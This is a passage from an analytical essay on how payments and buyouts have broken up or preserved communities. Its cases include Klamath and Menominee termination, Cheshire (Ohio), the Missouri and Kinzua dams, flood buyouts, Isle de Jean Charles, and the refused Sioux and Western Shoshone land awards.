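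Senator Arthur Watkins, a leading supporter of termination, had gone to the Menominee General Council to ask for its agreement. According to Daily Kos, a political blog and not a strong source for a senator's words, he said that Congress had already decided to terminate the tribe and that members would not get their money until afterwards. The council then voted 169 to 5 for termination in principle, though many members stayed away in protest and many who voted thought they were deciding on the payment. The Act itself confirms that Congress linked the payment to termination, but payments were under way by August 1954, years before the deadline for ending supervision. Members therefore had to accept the plan for termination to get the money, but they did not have to wait for it to be carried out.

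This is worse than a low price because the $1,500 was the tribe's own money, part of it compensation for earlier wrongs, and Congress used it to get agreement to a further loss. Any party that holds a community's compensation and controls when to release it can do the same.

The Menominee recovered some of what they had lost. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that their hunting and fishing rights had survived the 1954 Act, because their treaty had set the land aside "for a home, to be held as Indian lands are held". Ada Deer, a Menominee leader, and the organisation DRUMS lobbied Congress to restore the tribe, and President Nixon signed the restoration Act on 22 December 1973.

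### How separate offers can dissolve a community

Dividing the Klamath's property took an Act of Congress. But where members own their homes separately, a private buyer may be able to break up a community just by making offers in the right order.

Suppose 100 households live in a village. Each values staying at $150,000 while everyone else stays, but that value falls by $1,000 for every household that leaves, perhaps because the school shrinks and the shop closes. A buyer offers each household $120,000, and nobody accepts.

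The buyer then offers 31 of the households $151,000. Each gains $1,000 by selling, so they accept. Staying is now worth only $119,000 to the other 69, so they accept the $120,000 they refused before.

| | Price for each household | Total paid | Change for each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 31 households | $151,000 | $4,681,000 | +$1,000 |
| Other 69 households | $120,000 | $8,280,000 | −$30,000 |
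| Whole village | | $12,961,000 | |

The buyer has paid about $12.96 million for something its members valued at $15 million, without forcing or deceiving anyone. But sellers have no reason to count the harm to their neighbours. The first household to leave gains $1,000 but costs the other 99 households $1,000 each, or $99,000 altogether. If the land is worth $14 million to the buyer, he makes about $1 million from a purchase that costs the villagers about $2 million.

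So far, the households have only reacted to what their neighbours have already done. People who look further ahead might sell sooner. A household that expects everyone else to leave compares the $120,000 offer with the $51,000 that staying would be worth if it were the last one left. If every household expects this, they all accept the first offer and the buyer pays just $12 million, but if they all expect the others to stay, nobody sells. A rumour that the village is finished could therefore help the buyer more than a higher price would. The Klamath faced a similar problem, since each adult had to choose without knowing how much of the tribe would be left.

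The buyer's plan can also fail. If he needs every house, he faces the same holdout problem as the town that wanted Guidacres. If 70 households made a binding agreement not to sell, no more than 30 could leave, and staying would never be worth less than the $120,000 on offer. A collective vote on the original offer would also protect the households, since all 100 prefer to stay.

### Cheshire, Ohio

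In 2002 the power company American Electric Power bought most of Cheshire, a village of 221 people next to its Gavin coal plant. New pollution-control equipment had begun causing a blue haze of sulfuric acid the previous year, and residents complained of burning eyes and sores on their lips. They hired lawyers, who suggested that the company buy the village. The company agreed to pay $20 million for about 90 homes and 200 parcels of land, on condition that the sellers not sue over later illnesses. Sidoti reported in *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* that the price was roughly three times the value of each property.

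Parchomovsky and Siegelman (2004), in *Selling Mayberry*, ask why so few residents held out. The plant was worth far more than the village, so an owner who refused to sell might have hoped for a large payment. They argue that the usual economic account of such bargains neglects the role of community and how residents' decisions depend on one another.

Some residents described this kind of dependence at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*, Scott Lucas, a former mayor, said he would have been happy to stay but feared that his house would be worth almost nothing if he did not sell. Chuck Reynolds, who owned the bait shop, told Sidoti that he saw little point in staying because the company would eventually take everyone's land. Both men seem to have judged the offer partly by what they expected to happen to the village.

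In other respects, the sale was quite different from the example. American Electric Power (2002) stated that it had not negotiated with individual owners. The residents and their lawyers made the proposal and decided how to share the money, so the company did not pay the first sellers a premium and the rest a lower price. Many sellers were also glad to leave. Ron Hammond, a village councilman, had a daughter with breathing problems and did not want his family to live with the pollution. Jennifer Harrison, the town clerk, said she and her husband could never have sold their house otherwise.

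But these residents were comparing the offer with life beside a plant that had already made the village less pleasant and their houses harder to sell. An offer of three times a house's value may not be generous if the buyer's own activities have reduced that value. The example starts with the offers, so it leaves out that a powerful neighbour can make staying less attractive before making any.

The company's limited needs may also help explain why only about a dozen people refused to sell. It wanted riverfront land for unloading coal and could have withdrawn if the sale had not included the parcels it needed most. Once it had enough land, it did not mind if some people stayed, so an owner elsewhere in the village had little bargaining power. One holdout, 82-year-old Boots Hern, told the Los Angeles Times that she was not leaving the house she and her husband had built. She told Sidoti that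 $1.5 million would be a fair price, compared with the $242,700 she had been offered, and that she had picked out another house. The Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company* later reported that she would move for $1 million. She was probably both attached to her home and bargaining over it.

The dispute hurt the community even before anyone moved. Gladys Rife, another holdout, said it set friends, neighbours and families against one another, and people just outside the village were angry that the company had left them out. The council had considered dissolving the village, but American Electric Power announced that the village's legal status would not change and that it could "preserve the community". *When the lights go out in Cheshire* (Buckley, 2010) describes the purchase and "subsequent demolition" of the town, but Cheshire still exists and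 kept its local government. Most of its residents left, and those who remained tried to enlarge the village by annexing nearby properties. It had 123 residents in 2020.

### Neighbours who sell together

Homeowners along Pageland Lane in Prince William County, Virginia, joined together to sell more than 2,000 acres to two data-centre companies, QTS and Compass, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Prince William County residents look to sell land outside Gainesville*. Most of the homeowners had at least ten acres each. The companies planned a complex called the Digital Gateway next to a Civil War battlefield.

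Data Center Frontier's *Neighbor vs. Neighbor* reports that data-centre land in the county sold for about $270,000 an acre in 2018 and later for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, so ten acres would bring $15 million to $25 million at the later prices. With a joint sale, no seller had to worry about being left alone among data centres in a house nobody wanted. Residents of nearby Sanders Lane soon tried to arrange a sale of their own.

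Selling together protected the owners from being played off against each other, but it did not protect neighbours who wanted the area to stay as it was. Residents and preservationists sued the county over its approval of the project. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the county stopped defending the approval in April 2026, after losing in court and spending $1.72 million. *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the project ended a few months later, when QTS also withdrew from the case. On 7 July the county board refused to rezone another 1,940 acres of homes and small farms for a different data-centre complex.

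Owners in both places were still free to sell their land. The board's control over zoning mattered because a company will not pay $2 million an acre for a data-centre site if it cannot build a data centre there. A protected community that controls land use could defend itself in the same way, even if its members own their homes outright. In the earlier example, the buyer would have no reason to spend $12.96 million on the village if it had to remain one.

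This defence depends on the governing body staying firm. The same county had approved the Digital Gateway three years before the project collapsed. A rich buyer may also try to remove the opposition. *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land* reports that an employee of the home builder Stanley Martin told a county supervisor by phone that the company would consider buying out every dissenting homeowner in a nearby subdivision. Buying the roughly 170 homes in and around it might have cost over $100 million, but the builder stood to make a $700 million deal. If the people who object to a project are also the voters who elect the board, buying their homes could change the zoning too.

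### The right to leave and be paid

One objection is that members have a right to leave and should be paid for what they own. A woman may want to move for work or because she can't stand the council, but if all her savings are in a house she isn't allowed to sell, she may be unable to go. This objection is serious because a community that keeps its members by trapping their savings protects its own autonomy at the expense of theirs.

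The cost of a ban on selling depends on how many households want to leave. Suppose some of the 100 households value staying at only $60,000, whatever their neighbours do. An offer of $120,000 would make each of them $60,000 better off. If there is only one such household, its departure would cost the others $99,000 in total. A ban would prevent an overall loss, but that household would forgo $60,000 to protect the others. If there are 80, they would gain $4.8 million by selling, while the remaining 20 would lose $80,000 each, or $1.6 million in total. A ban would then leave the 100 households $3.2 million worse off overall. With these numbers, a ban causes an overall loss once more than 40 households want to leave.

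A ban can also make people poorer while they stay. Banks are reluctant to lend against a house that they cannot sell if the borrower stops paying. American Indian land has another problem, which the Congressional Research Service calls fractionation. When individual plots pass to several heirs in each generation, they can end up with so many owners that the land becomes difficult to use or transfer. Some owners' accounts receive so little that they may cost more to run than they contain.

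A right to leave need not include a right to sell the community's land to an outsider. Someone who emigrates from the United States can sell her house, but she doesn't receive a share of the national forests. A protected community could similarly pay a departing member for her home and keep the land. She would then be paid without the buyer getting the site.

The village would have difficulty finding the money. At $120,000 each, ten departures would cost it $1.2 million. If 78 percent of the households left, as with the Klamath, it would need $9.36 million and would probably have to sell land. An annual limit on payments would prevent a rush, but some people would have to wait.

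The Klamath Act made the choice harsher than necessary by requiring members to give up their tribal membership to get their money. It also let parents choose for their children. A guarantee could let people sell a home without losing their membership, and let children decide for themselves when they grow up. This would have given those who left a way to return to the community even after they had spent the money, though it would not have saved the Klamath forest.

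## See what became of communities that were paid to move

Klamath adults could at least choose between cash and a share of the forest, but when a valley is flooded for a reservoir, everyone on the valley floor has to leave. In the mid-twentieth century, federal dams on the Missouri and Allegheny rivers flooded some of the best land on several reservations. Congress paid the tribes, which have had about sixty or seventy years to rebuild.

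### Fort Berthold and the Garrison Dam

The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara peoples, known together as the Three Affiliated Tribes, farmed and ranched along the Missouri River on the Fort Berthold Reservation. In April 1946 the Army Corps of Engineers began building the Garrison Dam, whose reservoir would cover their bottomlands. According to Prairie Public's *Bottomlands Relocation*, the Corps changed its design to protect the town of Williston but did nothing to protect the tribes. Because of an 1851 treaty, Congress halted spending on the dam until the tribes had a settlement. Their chairman, George Gillette, wept at the signing in 1948. According to the National Library of Medicine's *1953*, he said the tribes would "sell the best part of our reservation".

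The reservoir covered 152,360 acres, about a quarter of the reservation. *Indian Issues* (2007), testimony by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites an Interior Department estimate that 289 families lived there, 78 percent of the families on the reservation. Cultural Survival reports that more than 90 percent of the population had to move. The tribes lost all their irrigable land and, by one count, 94 percent of their farmland. They also lost their headquarters and their hospital, which had no replacement until 2011. Water divided the rest of the reservation into five sections.

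It is less clear how much income reservation families lost. In the 1980s a consultant for the tribes put the loss at about $178 million, assuming that these families had earned as much in 1950 as the median American family. GAO's *Indian Issues* (1991) disputes that assumption because reported incomes were much lower, and cautions that any estimate would be partly speculative. The loss of the farmland is certain, but some of the later poverty probably predated the flood.

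The tribes kept a government, which was still negotiating with Washington decades later. Its chairman, Marcus Wells, testified before the U.S. Senate in 2007.

### Paying a second time

Congress could find no comparable land sales, so it based the first payment on its own assessment of the losses. In 1949 it settled on $12.6 million, of which about $5.1 million was for land, buildings, and moving people and graves. The other $7.5 million covered all remaining claims, including spiritual ties to the land and the tribes' claim to a homeland. More than half the payment was therefore for things that market value usually leaves out, but the total was still far less than the tribes had asked for. The dam had already been under construction for three years, and GAO found documents suggesting that the tribes accepted because they feared they would get even less if they held out.

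In 1992 Congress acknowledged that the first payment had not been just and added $149.2 million. The figure came from a method that GAO had proposed the year before:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price the tribes asked in 1949 | $21,981,000 |
| Amount Congress paid | −$12,605,625 |
| Shortfall | $9,375,375 |
| Shortfall adjusted for inflation to 1990 | $51.8 million |
| Shortfall with interest at corporate bond rates to 1990 | $149.2 million |

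Congress chose the highest figure in the range. The bond rate is equivalent to about 7 percent a year, compounded. At the 5 percent simple interest used in the Black Hills award, the same shortfall would have grown to only about $28 million.

A joint committee of the tribes and the Interior Department had recommended between $178.4 million and $411.8 million. GAO rejected that range because the consultants had overestimated the tribes' earlier income and had not subtracted the first payment. Senator Kent Conrad, who wrote the 1992 bill, told ICT that he had never thought the final amount was fair, but that it was the best the tribes could get at the time.

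GAO's method is easy to check, but it treats the 1949 asking price as the land's true value. GAO recognised that the tribes were not willing sellers and may have been at a disadvantage. People who expect to lose their land anyway may ask for less than they would if they could refuse. The method corrects for Congress paying less than the tribes asked, but not for any effect of that pressure on the asking price.

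Congress eventually paid a second time for the losses of all seven reservations that the Missouri dams flooded. GAO warns against comparing the amounts directly because they are in dollars from different years and the reservations' losses differed.

| Reservation | Acres flooded | First payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Berthold | 152,360 | $12.6 million (1947–49) | $149.2 million (1992) |
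| Cheyenne River | 104,420 | $10.6 million (1954) | $290.7 million (2000) |
| Standing Rock | 55,994 | $12.3 million (1958) | $90.6 million (1992) |
| Lower Brule | 22,296 | $4.3 million (1958–62) | $39.3 million (1997) |
| Crow Creek | 15,597 | $5.9 million (1958–62) | $27.5 million (1996) |
| Yankton | 2,851 | $0.2 million (1952–54) | $23.0 million (2002) |
| Santee | 593 | $0.05 million (1958) | $4.8 million (2002) |

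Many of the people who had to rebuild their homes never benefited from the second payments, because these came at least 34 years after the first. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Decades later, two tribes get compensation for lost land* reports that displaced Yankton families had received an average of $5,605 each, years late and too little to cover resettlement. But Congress put the later money into development funds for the tribes, which gave their governments money to plan with.

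At four of the seven reservations, between 45 and 64 percent of the first payment was for "rehabilitation". GAO says this money was meant to improve the tribes' social and economic conditions and to prepare some of them for the end of federal supervision. The government could therefore compensate a tribe for its land while hoping to stop dealing with it as a tribe.

### The Seneca Nation and the Kinzua Dam

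The Seneca Nation of western New York had an unusually strong written guarantee. In the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, the United States acknowledged that the Nation owned its land and promised never to claim it. The land would remain the Nation's until it chose to sell, a form of protection that Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule.

The Army Corps of Engineers wanted to build the Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania to help protect Pittsburgh from floods. The Senecas went to court and lost. In *Seneca Nation of Indians v. Brucker* (1958), the D.C. Circuit noted that when Congress funded the project, it knew that the reservoir would flood Seneca land, that the Nation was unwilling to give the land up, and that the government could take it by eminent domain. The Nation's refusal therefore helped show that Congress had knowingly overridden its treaty with the Nation.

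The government took an easement, a right to flood the land, on 10,000 acres. The Seneca Nation's *Public Notice* describes destroyed homes and settlements, families forced to higher ground, and the loss of all use of the Nation's land below 1,365 feet in elevation. That land was about a third of the Allegany Reservation. According to American Heritage's *Cornplanter, Can You Swim?*, the Senecas called the reservoir "Lake Perfidy".

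In an August 1964 Act, Congress awarded the Seneca Nation $15 million for relocation and rehabilitation. Section 18 barred the Interior Department from expanding its services to the Senecas except as the Act required, and gave it three years to submit a plan for "complete withdrawal of Federal supervision" over the Nation (U.S. Congress, 1964). The Senecas had asked Congress to honour a treaty, and now risked losing the federal relationship the treaty depended on.

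The Bureau of Indian Affairs met several times with the Senecas about the plan, and their council passed a resolution opposing "any form of termination". The department sent Congress a bill anyway, but it did not pass. In 1974 the Bureau still dealt with the Nation as a tribe and published a plan for spending the Nation's share of $5.5 million won for older land sales. As recently as 2023, the Nation's council passed a resolution concerning the flooded land.

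The Nation's resistance helped it survive, and so did the timing of the dam. GAO reports that support for termination in Congress had begun to fade in the late 1950s because tribal groups opposed it. If the dam had come ten years earlier, the same section 18 might have ended federal recognition of the Senecas, as the 1954 Act did for the Klamath. The $15 million could help families rebuild, but it did not protect the Nation from losing recognition.

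### Why money often fails to restore a livelihood

The sociologist Michael Cernea, who led the World Bank's work on social safeguards in the 1990s, identified eight ways displacement tends to make people poorer. They can lose their land, jobs and homes. They can also become marginalised, go short of food, fall ill or die sooner, lose access to common property such as forests and fisheries, and see their community break up, which Cernea called "social disarticulation".

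He argued that compensation alone cannot deal with these risks, even if the government pays it in full. Suppose a family gets half its living from 20 acres of crops and half from fish and firewood that belong to nobody in particular. The government pays the market price of the 20 acres, and the family buys 20 equally good acres elsewhere. The family has replaced all the land it owned but has lost the fish and firewood that provided half its living. If hundreds of other displaced families are looking for land at the same time, land prices may also rise, so that the payment no longer buys 20 acres.

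It would help if the government also paid for the fish and firewood. The consultant for the Standing Rock Sioux tried to include such losses, down to the higher price of fence posts after the reservoir covered the trees. But money can replace land only if someone is selling similar land, and Fort Berthold had no irrigable land left at any price. Cernea wanted projects to invest in the people they displaced so that they would have a new source of income, such as a share of a dam's revenue.

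The anthropologist Thayer Scudder surveyed the results of resettlement at 50 large dams around the world. He had enough information to judge living standards at 44 of them:

| Living standards of most resettled people | Dams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worsened | 36 | 82% |
| Restored | 5 | 11% |
| Improved | 3 | 7% |

Scudder could only include dams that researchers had studied, so the percentages may not hold for all dams. Scholars may be drawn to disasters, which would make the results look worse than they typically are. But projects with foreign lenders and outside observers may treat people better than most. IIED's *Resettlement from large dams*, a review of the research, likewise found that good outcomes were much rarer than bad ones. International lenders kept improving their rules, but the published studies did not show that displaced people were doing any better.

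Scudder at first saw the few successes as evidence that resettlement could work if a project had capable staff, enough money, political will, and the participation of the people who had to move. He later became more pessimistic. River Resource Hub's *Large Dams Just Aren't Worth the Cost* reports that by the age of 84, after a career that began with the removal of 57,000 Tonga people in 1956, he had concluded that large dams were not worth their cost.

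Scudder's categories describe living standards, which can recover without a community regaining any power. A World Bank evaluation found that resettlement succeeded even in remote parts of China, such as Yantan, because the government had a clear mandate to restore people's incomes. This was a good result for the households, but it depended on the state's commitment and does not show that the villages could have refused to move.

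### Homes the government buys after floods

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funds the largest program in the United States for moving people away from floods. The program uses voluntary buyouts, in which local officials offer homeowners the pre-flood market value of their houses and demolish the houses they buy. It has moved about 50,000 families since the 1980s, according to WHYY's *Climate change is causing people to move. They usually stay local*.

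Rice University researchers traced nearly 10,000 homeowners who sold between 1990 and 2017 and found that most did not move far (*When homes flood, who retreats and to where*, The Conversation). The median drive from the old home to the new one was 7.4 miles. AccuWeather reports that almost 74 percent stayed within 20 miles and that sellers cut their flood risk by up to 65 percent.

*FEMA buyouts vs. risky real estate* (Elliott and Banerjee, 2025) mapped the moves of more than 70,000 people who left areas with buyout programs between 2007 and 2017, including neighbours who moved without a buyout. About 14 out of 15 moved through the ordinary property market, passing the flood risk to someone else. Moves averaged 5 to 10 miles, and Elliott and Banerjee infer from this that most people were keeping their local ties.

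This is plausible for a job, a church or a grandmother across town, but it doesn't show that neighbours stayed together. If two next-door neighbours each move 7.4 miles in random directions, they end up about 9 miles apart on average. A street of 30 households could scatter across a county without anyone moving far. Researchers would need to measure the distances between former neighbours to find out whether a community had survived.

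Buyouts may also change the neighbourhood for those who stay. Grist reports that Elliott found white families in racially mixed areas of Houston much more likely to accept a buyout than their Hispanic neighbours. Tenants have less choice, since they have to leave if the landlord sells and receive none of the sale price.

### The group move from Isle de Jean Charles

Isle de Jean Charles, on the coast of Louisiana, has shrunk from about 22,000 acres in 1955 to 320. Most of its people belonged to the Jean Charles Choctaw Nation, a tribe of about 775 members that Louisiana recognises but the federal government does not. Storms had already driven many of them away, and the tribe's leaders planned a new settlement where everyone could live together again. In 2016 the federal government granted $48.3 million for the move. By 2024, 37 households had moved to the New Isle, about 40 miles north.

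Nobody took the island by eminent domain, and the residents could have stayed until the sea made it uninhabitable. The case is still useful because the original plan was to move the community together, which individual buyouts are not designed to do.

The tribe could not receive the grant directly without federal recognition, so the money went to a state agency. EarthRights International's *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2023), filed on the tribe's behalf, alleges that the agency then cut the tribe's leaders out of decisions. The agency also set stricter conditions for members whom storms had displaced before 2012. This made it harder to bring the tribe back together, since the plan was supposed to reunite those members with their relatives.

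State officials replied that federal rules prevented them from choosing residents by tribe. Some islanders belonged to another tribe, the United Houma Nation, or to none. Mathew Sanders, who led the project for the state, said in Floodlight's *As millions face climate relocation, the nation’s first attempt sparks warnings* that residents had not wanted either tribe to represent them. If he is right, giving the tribe full control would have overridden the wishes of some of the people moving. But the state could have let the residents govern the new settlement themselves, and it did not.

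*How a 'model' for climate migration became a cautionary tale* (Dance, 2026) reports that the state set up a homeowners association even though residents had rejected the idea. A regional planning commission now runs the association. Keith Brunet, who remembered once using a shotgun to keep anglers off the island, received a letter at the New Isle telling him to clean up his carport.

Residents also complained of leaking pipes, flooded floors and repairs they had to pay for themselves. The state says builders dealt with problems under warranty, and the Louisiana Office of Community Development's *Isle de Jean Charles Resettlement* states that every home stands above the 500-year floodplain. But in PBS's *Native tribe in Louisiana highlights challenges of climate-driven relocation*, Roch Naquin called his new house the most luxurious he had ever lived in. He lives next door to his nephew,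 as he did on the island.

The state offered free lots to other islanders, but none could afford to build on them. A charity then built houses priced at $229,000 and $239,000, which stood empty for months. Baurick reports that people who had taken new homes could no longer live on or improve their island property, although the state spent millions on the island's road, docks and fishing facilities. Developers have since become interested in building cabins for visitors.

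The grant comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 37 households, though it also had to pay for land and infrastructure. The residents still did not get control of the settlement. The tribe withdrew its complaint in January 2026. The Jean Charles Choctaw Nation (2026) stands by the allegations but says the federal housing department had lost much of its capacity to enforce civil rights law.

A similar move in Mexico kept neighbours together but took them away from their work. In 2024 the government gave 51 families from El Bosque, a fishing village that the sea was destroying, new houses 7.5 miles inland. Grist's *2 years after Mexico relocated their climate-ravaged community, residents struggle to adapt* reports that Viviana Velázquez earns about 50 pesos and some fish for helping to unload a boat. The taxi there and back costs 240 pesos, so she can no longer do this every day. The families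 had asked to live closer to the coast, but officials said they would probably be flooded again within a few years.

### How the communities fare on the test for autonomy

| Community | Land under its own rules | A body that decides | Continuing membership | Power to refuse the next taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Affiliated Tribes | On the remaining reservation | Yes | Yes | Not against Congress |
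| Seneca Nation | On its remaining land | Yes | Yes | Not against Congress |
| Jean Charles Choctaw Nation | Not at the New Isle | Yes, but the state did not let it decide | Yes, but members are scattered | No |
| Neighbourhoods bought out after floods | None before or after | Usually none | No formal membership | Each owner can refuse a buyout |

These results can't be attributed to the payments alone, because communities aren't displaced at random. The Corps' decision to protect Williston suggests that political influence affects who has to move, so comparing displaced and undisturbed towns would partly measure how much power each had to begin with. The tribes were also poor before the dams, and federal policy toward them was changing at the same time. There are so few tribal cases that one different decision in Congress could have changed the overall pattern. Flood buyouts provide a larger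 sample, but the people who accept an offer may differ from those who refuse.

The two communities that do best on the test both kept land close to what they lost, so people could move without leaving their own government's territory. Both also had governments that the United States already recognised. These governments could manage a payment, oppose termination or return to Congress forty years later to ask for more. The Jean Charles Choctaw Nation had a chief and a plan, but without federal recognition it could not receive the grant for its own move.

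The amount of money explains much less. The New Isle cost a lot per household, but its residents have less control over their surroundings than they had on the island. The Three Affiliated Tribes received too little in 1949, as Congress later admitted, but they still have a government and a reservation.

Household welfare seems to depend more on whether people can earn a living in the new place and whether someone is responsible for making sure they do. Having a say in the move probably helps too. According to the National Academies, the residents of Niobrara, Nebraska, decided for themselves to relocate their village of almost 500 people after a flood on the Missouri in the late nineteenth century. They had no large federal program to pay for the move, but no outside agency chose which of them could come.

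## When the community refuses the money

Five Sioux tribes accepted payment when the Missouri dams flooded their land, and again when Congress paid a second time. The same five are among the eight tribes that refuse the Black Hills award, so their refusal evidently does not come from a general objection to taking money for land. The Western Shoshone of Nevada also left an award untouched for decades, until Congress ordered the government to pay it out to individuals.

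An ordinary landowner gains nothing by refusing payment, because the government deposits the money for her to collect and takes title anyway. A tribe might gain something, since Congress can always reopen an old dispute, and a tribe that has never taken the money can still say it never agreed to the loss.

### Why Sioux leaders leave the award in trust

Tribal leaders most often say they refuse the award because collecting it would turn the taking into a sale. They also regard the Black Hills as sacred. Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala Sioux who has spent much of his career on the case, told PBS NewsHour that the Hills are "the spiritual center of the Sioux nation".

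Leaders also object that the award reflects nineteenth-century land values, which they consider a fraction of what the gold, timber and minerals have since been worth. Lionel Bordeaux, president of a university on the Rosebud Reservation, expected members to spend individual payments within a week or two. Theresa Two Bulls, a former Oglala president, feared that accepting the money would end the government's remaining treaty obligations and deepen her people's poverty.

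Congress could meet some of these objections by raising the amount or putting it in a common fund, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks the land can't be sold. Two Bulls's fear is harder to assess. An award for land settles a claim about that land, and the judgment did not end the tribes' federal recognition. But Congress did tie a payment to termination for the Menominee, so a tribe can reasonably ask what else it would be accepting along with the money.

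The Sioux also have reason to distrust the claims process. Besides the Black Hills claim (Docket 74-B), they had a claim for land they ceded in the 1868 treaty at too low a price (Docket 74-A). According to Gonzalez, in Red Lodge (2011), *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*, an appeals court suggested the tribes' lawyers could agree on the government's offsets without asking their clients, and the lawyers did so. The offsets reduced the award from $43,949,700 to $40,245,807. Gonzalez puts the land at 48 million acres, so the reduced award comes to about 84 cents an acre. Two of the eight tribes asked to be released from the settlement, but the courts refused.

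### The attempts to get land instead

The Oglala sued in 1980 for the return of the Black Hills, but the federal courts dismissed the case because Congress had made the claims process the only remedy. Returning the land would therefore take an act of Congress. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey introduced a bill to return the federally owned parts of the Hills, and he tried again in 1987. The bill attracted co-sponsors but never passed either house, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota in *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011).

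Two of the eight tribes eventually withdrew their support, which Bradley called a mystery in his memoir. Part of the reason was probably a rival plan from Phillip Stevens, a California businessman who told the Sioux they could get billions of dollars more. If so, the refusal to accept any price was less unanimous than it looked, since some people were holding out for a higher one.

President Obama later offered to meet the tribes if they could agree on a proposal. PBS NewsHour reported that Edward Charging Elk, a member of the Rosebud tribe, suggested that Congress return 1.3 million acres, relabel the trust money as back rent, and pay about $7 million a year from then on. Calling the money rent is a clever way around the main objection, because owners collect rent. Accepting the money as rent would support the tribes' claim that the land was still theirs.

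### How much is in the fund

The Interior Department invests the money for the tribes, and the balance is not public. Published estimates vary widely. A 2009 book cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota put the Black Hills award above $650 million. In 2011, *Judge dismisses lawsuit that sought to disburse Black Hills trust* gave a figure of more than $900 million, while PBS NewsHour reported $1.3 billion. Giago (2022), in *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land*, described the award as only "approaching 1 billion dollars." Other press accounts go as high as $2 billion.

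Some of these figures may include Docket 74-A and others may not. If the fund held $900 million in 2011 and earned 3 percent a year, it would hold about $1.4 billion in 2026, so a range of $1 billion to $2 billion is plausible.

In early 2025 CNN reporter Casey Tolan filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the department's latest statement of the balance. The department notified the Oglala, who objected. Their president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request "an underhanded way" to make the tribe implicitly accept the award, as Nauman (2025) reported in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request*. He also asked why CNN had become interested just as the Trump administration was cutting funds for tribes. No official balance has become public since. In an earlier request, *US v Sioux Nation funds*, Williams (2023), a private citizen, asked a different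 Interior office, which replied that it had no such records.

In its written objection, the tribe gave two practical reasons for secrecy. Companies would bargain harder with tribes they knew had a large fund, and members would press their councils to distribute it. The worry about companies is sensible, but the worry about members is more troubling, because people can't properly judge a policy of refusal without knowing how much they are refusing. Red Lodge reported in 2011 that most of the tribes were reluctant to tell even their own members the exact amount.

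Nobody has drawn up a list of the people who would share the money, so their number is also unclear. The eight tribes probably have well over 100,000 enrolled members in total. The census counts more people than that as Sioux, but some of them belong to tribes with no part in the award. The table shows an equal share under a range of assumptions.

| Fund | 100,000 people | 150,000 people | 200,000 people |
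|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10,000 | $6,700 | $5,000 |
| $1.5 billion | $15,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $2 billion | $20,000 | $13,300 | $10,000 |

If the tribes kept the usual minimum of 20 percent for common needs, each share would be a fifth smaller. Bordeaux is right that such sums would not change a reservation's economy for long. But a family of five might receive about $40,000, and in a place where PBS NewsHour reported unemployment above 80 percent, that could buy a reliable car and repair a house.

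### The members who sued for their share

In 2009, nineteen members of the eight tribes sued the Interior Department to make it distribute the money, and wanted to represent as many as 50,000 others. People who favoured payment argued that the government would never return the Black Hills, so the tribes were giving up money for land they would never get. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe joined the case to oppose the plaintiffs.

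Judge Lawrence Piersol of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota dismissed the suit in 2011. He held that the award belonged to the tribes as political bodies and that no individual member had an enforceable right to a share. The court also could not decide the case without the tribes, because taking the money might extinguish their claim to the land. The tribes had sovereign immunity, so nobody could sue them without their consent or an Act of Congress. All eight tribes had passed resolutions against any distribution.

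Piersol called the members' wish for a share before they died "understandable", but he treated their disagreement with their councils as an internal tribal matter. This was a real but limited victory for tribal self-government, because a federal judge accepted that the councils could speak for the tribes on the most valuable thing they had, even when some members strongly objected.

Those members could still try to elect councils that favoured payment. But without an Act of Congress, nobody can divide the award unless all the tribes' governments agree, so a majority at Rosebud could vote for payment and still get nothing because another tribe refused. This rule protects a tribe from being outvoted by its neighbours, but it makes the refusal much harder to reverse than most political decisions.

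The rule does not bind Congress, which could pass a law distributing the whole fund. Red Lodge reports that Obama had said he would not support a forced distribution, but a later president could take a different view.

### An award for land lost by "gradual encroachment"

Congress passed such a law for the Western Shoshone. In the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley, their bands gave the United States certain rights in a territory that stretched from Idaho to southern California. Many Western Shoshone maintain that they never gave up the land itself.

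The Te-Moak bands of Western Shoshone filed a claim with the Indian Claims Commission in 1951. The Commission found that the Western Shoshone had lost their land through "gradual encroachment" by settlers and others, so no treaty of cession or Act of Congress fixed the date of the loss. It used the land's 1872 value and awarded $26,145,189.89, without interest for the century before the award. Most of the land, which ICT puts at some 24 million acres, is still public. For that area, the award comes to about $1.09 an acre.

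In the 1970s a group of Western Shoshone tried to stop the claim, arguing that they still owned much of the land and that an award would help the government deny it. The Court of Claims ruled that they had come forward too late. The Te-Moak council, which had originally brought the claim, then turned against it too and asked for a delay, but the tribunal, which Congress had set up to help tribes, pressed ahead with the payment.

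### When a deposit counts as payment

Mary and Carrie Dann, two Western Shoshone sisters, ran a ranch in Nevada. In 1974 the government sued them for grazing livestock on federal land without a permit. They replied that the land belonged to the Western Shoshone. The government cited the Commission's award, since payment of an award barred any further claim in the matter. But the money was in a Treasury account, and no Western Shoshone had received any of it.

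The Court of Appeals decided that moving the money into a trust account for the tribe was not yet payment. In United States v. Dann (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It relied on a general rule that a debtor who pays a trustee for the creditor's benefit has settled the debt. The government owed the tribe $26 million and was also the tribe's trustee, so it settled the debt when it moved the money into the trust account.

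The rule is sensible when the trustee is independent. Someone who owes a child money and pays it to her guardian should not have to pay again because the child hasn't spent it. But the rule works badly when the debtor is also the guardian and the creditor has said she doesn't want the money. Under this rule, a tribe cannot prevent payment by refusing it. The Sioux award is also in a federal trust account, so by the same reasoning the government has probably already paid them, whatever their councils have resolved.

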